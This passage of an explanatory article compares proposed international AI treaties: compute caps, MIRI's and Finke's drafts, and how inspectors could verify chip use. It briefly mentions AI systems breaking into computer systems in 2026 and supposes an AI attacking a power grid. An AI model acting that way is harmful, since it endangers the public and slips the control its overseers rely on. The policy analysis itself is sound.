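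An official body would also have to test new models regularly to find out how fast the compute requirement was falling, because threefold is an average and progress can be sudden. The transformer, the design on which language models are based, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of seven. Governments would have to let this body lower the cap without a new treaty. Companies would resist, because each reduction would ban training runs that had been legal the year before. Technical progress made tighter limits on CFCs easier to accept, but in AI it reduces the compute needed for the banned activity.

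A falling cap would eventually apply to small computers. Starting from 10²⁵ operations, it would pass 10²² after about six years. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single chip could then complete a banned run in under ten months. Scher and his colleagues say that monitoring people's own computers would be undesirable even if it were possible, so they also want to restrict research into more efficient methods. That might slow the cap's decline, but no government has tried it.

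### Proposed agreements

Proposals for an international agreement on AI differ in how much they would make uniform. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of the strictest type, a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. The table compares five more recent or more general designs.

| Design | Fixed for all members | Left to each state | Treatment of outsiders | How it ends |
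|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | General duties, a few specific bans, a list of protocols to negotiate | Stricter rules, and whether to join each protocol | Could lose access to markets and AI benefits | Usually no end date |
| Paris-style agreement | A duty to file a pledge and strengthen it | The type and level of the limit | Public pressure | Usually no end date, but members can leave |
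| Small, deep club | A common cap, security rules and tests | Most other rules | Members could withhold chips or market access | When members no longer gain from it |
| MIRI's draft | A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring of chips, limits on research | National enforcement, and most narrow or small-scale AI | Export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on facilities | When members judge development safe; a member can leave with 12 months' notice |
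| Finke's proposal | A cap on training compute | Development below the cap | Pressure to sign | After 5 years, unless members extend it or agree how to relax it; a member can leave with 4 months' notice |

#### A framework convention

Villalobos and Maas fear that without a broad convention, two rival regimes will emerge. The United States and its allies might write light rules on model safety, while China and countries that feel excluded write rules that stress sharing AI's benefits. A convention with vague duties could keep both groups in one system. It would also include specific bans where governments already agree, for instance on highly advanced systems that plan far ahead and whose goals may conflict with human aims. Members would have to negotiate a set list of protocols, perhaps by fixed dates.

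The bans would be the hardest part to agree on, because governments may all dislike the idea of an uncontrollable system without agreeing on how to recognise one. Leaving the details to later protocols is also riskier than it was with emissions. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did. If the compute needed for a given AI capability really kept falling threefold a year, it would drop by a factor of about 177,000 in that time.

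#### A Paris-style agreement

Under this design, each country would announce its own limits on AI, report on them and strengthen them every few years. More countries would probably join than if the limits were binding. Harvard International Review says such an agreement would have value as a symbol that rivals can still cooperate, but notes that most experts who compare AI with climate change would rather copy the climate scientists' panel than the climate treaties. The UN's new panel on AI is a step toward doing so.

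National pledges work badly for caps on training compute, because the highest cap in any country with enough chips determines what developers can build. If nine such countries pledge a cap of 10²⁵ operations and the tenth pledges 10²⁷, the limit for everyone is in effect 10²⁷. Pledges work better for emissions because each country's cuts add to the total, so even ten modest cuts achieve something. They would also suit incident reporting and consumer rules much better than training caps.

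#### A small club

A few committed countries could adopt a common cap without waiting for the rest. If the group included the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, it could also withhold both from outsiders. Most clubs of environmentally minded states have no similar way to put pressure on outsiders. Villalobos and Maas mention the usual criticism that informal clubs are too weak or leave out too many countries.

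How long a club of countries could limit AI development before others caught up would depend largely on whether China joined. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A club that included the United States but not China would presumably gain little more time than that, unless its control over chips slowed China down. If both countries joined, they could keep the limit for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up, and longer if they enforced it on others.

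*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post introducing a treaty proposal, describes a less drastic rule that a club could adopt. Above a compute threshold, developers would need rigorous audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Members would share the same threshold and procedure, but the institutes would judge which risks are acceptable, so strictness could still vary unless the institutes decided together.

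#### MIRI's halt

MIRI's draft treaty would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and get approval from inspectors of both countries. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about four times the cap.

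Members would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a smaller cluster could not easily break the main ban. But 16 chips could exceed the reporting threshold in under three weeks without any inspector noticing.

Under the draft treaty, a technical body would update the thresholds, and its director could change them in an emergency for up to thirty days without approval. Any longer change would need the approval of an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus. The draft sets the same limits for everyone but gives two countries a veto over changes to them. Other governments may find that hard to accept, though a treaty that gave 190 countries a veto could not keep up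 with the technology.

The treatment of outsiders is the most controversial part. If sanctions and other measures failed, members could use cyber or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack anyway, and that a treaty would at least impose conditions, such as publishing their reasons and ending the attack once the activity stops. The threat might be credible against a small country, but probably not against one with nuclear weapons, because the attack could itself cause a catastrophe.

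The drafters concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and would create powers that a government could abuse. They also say that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it, a point Scher and colleagues repeated when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The halt they propose could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of proven success in making AI systems do what people intend, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring.

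#### A cap with an end date

Finke considered how such a treaty should end. He looked at earlier agreements, including START and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found that none named specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly dealt with what happens when a member wants to leave early.

He proposes a five-year cap. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse. A fixed date is easy to verify and familiar to diplomats, but companies could spend the five years preparing to race as soon as the cap expired.

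Finke considers other conditions for ending the cap and finds problems with each. Members could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. They could defer to a council of experts, but governments might not accept its judgement of how much risk is tolerable. If ending the cap required a joint development project that included a particular country, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing to join.

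Finke and MIRI also disagree about how quickly a member should be able to leave. MIRI proposes twelve months, to give the other members time to make sure the departing country cannot build superintelligence. Finke proposes four months so that a member could respond if an outsider began to catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. He would not allow withdrawal if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

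As he acknowledges, his proposed cap on compute would not stop methods from improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after five years developers could stay within the original cap and match a run 243 times larger, unless the members had lowered the cap in the meantime.

### What inspectors could check

Rivals will not accept a common cap unless they can check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into finding the chips, making sure nobody uses them for a banned run, and confirming test results.

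Finding chips is the simplest part of checking compliance. If governments let them in, inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology. They could also track new chips from the factory. Hidden chips are harder to find, and intelligence agencies would have to look for them.

Inspectors could check how a data centre uses its chips by comparing the work it declares with the work it could have done. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days it could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors can confirm how 90% of the chips' time was used, the rest is enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That run would satisfy a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is three times MIRI's cap. A developer might also spread one run across several sites. Four data centres with the same unverified share could together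 exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors could confirm the declared work by repeating samples of it, but they would need a computer centre that both governments trusted with their companies' secrets, and none exists. Another method would be to limit how fast chips can exchange data with the outside, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but not easily for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

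In a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, Baker and colleagues conclude that six sources could each eventually provide separate evidence that a country was complying. One is security features built into the chips. Two are devices attached to the chips, one recording the data that passes between them and the other measuring things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

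The methods that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and trained them to lie. The technical methods are mostly unbuilt or untested, and a determined state could probably get around today's versions. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in less than two years, but that most methods would need years of research.

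Secure hardware could also prove that the model a company tests is the one it sells, but not that the test is any good, and the science of testing models is still young. Baker and his colleagues similarly argue that inspectors may confirm that a run stayed below a cap without being able to confirm that the cap was safe.

Large training runs are fairly visible because they need thousands of expensive chips. Research is harder to detect because a few people with a new idea may leave almost no physical trace. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of enforcing the cap on training runs in MIRI's draft than its restrictions on research.

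### Waiting for a crisis

Many supporters of a strict treaty admit that governments would reject it today but think a disaster or near miss could change their minds. MIRI says that governments often seem to lack the will to act until they suddenly have it. Baker and his colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a great shock can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly.

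The Cuban missile crisis is the better example for AI because it frightened both superpowers, giving each a reason to act. Within a year they had set up a direct communications line and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban.

Other crises led to weaker agreements. Those that followed Chernobyl and COVID-19 contained no strict common limits, and the break-ins by AI systems in 2026 led to the Call for Control, which is not binding. The break-ins were far less serious than a missile crisis, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a real disaster.

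A disaster could also make agreement harder. If an AI system attacked a country's power grid, that country might blame a rival and speed up its own AI programme. The disaster might also come too late for a cap on training to help. Scher and his colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which would take far more intrusive inspections.

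Governments that expect to act only after a crisis can still prepare for one. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips within their own borders, notifying each other of major training runs and testing inspection methods together. None of these steps would limit what either country may build. Inspection methods would take years to develop if work on them began only after a crisis.
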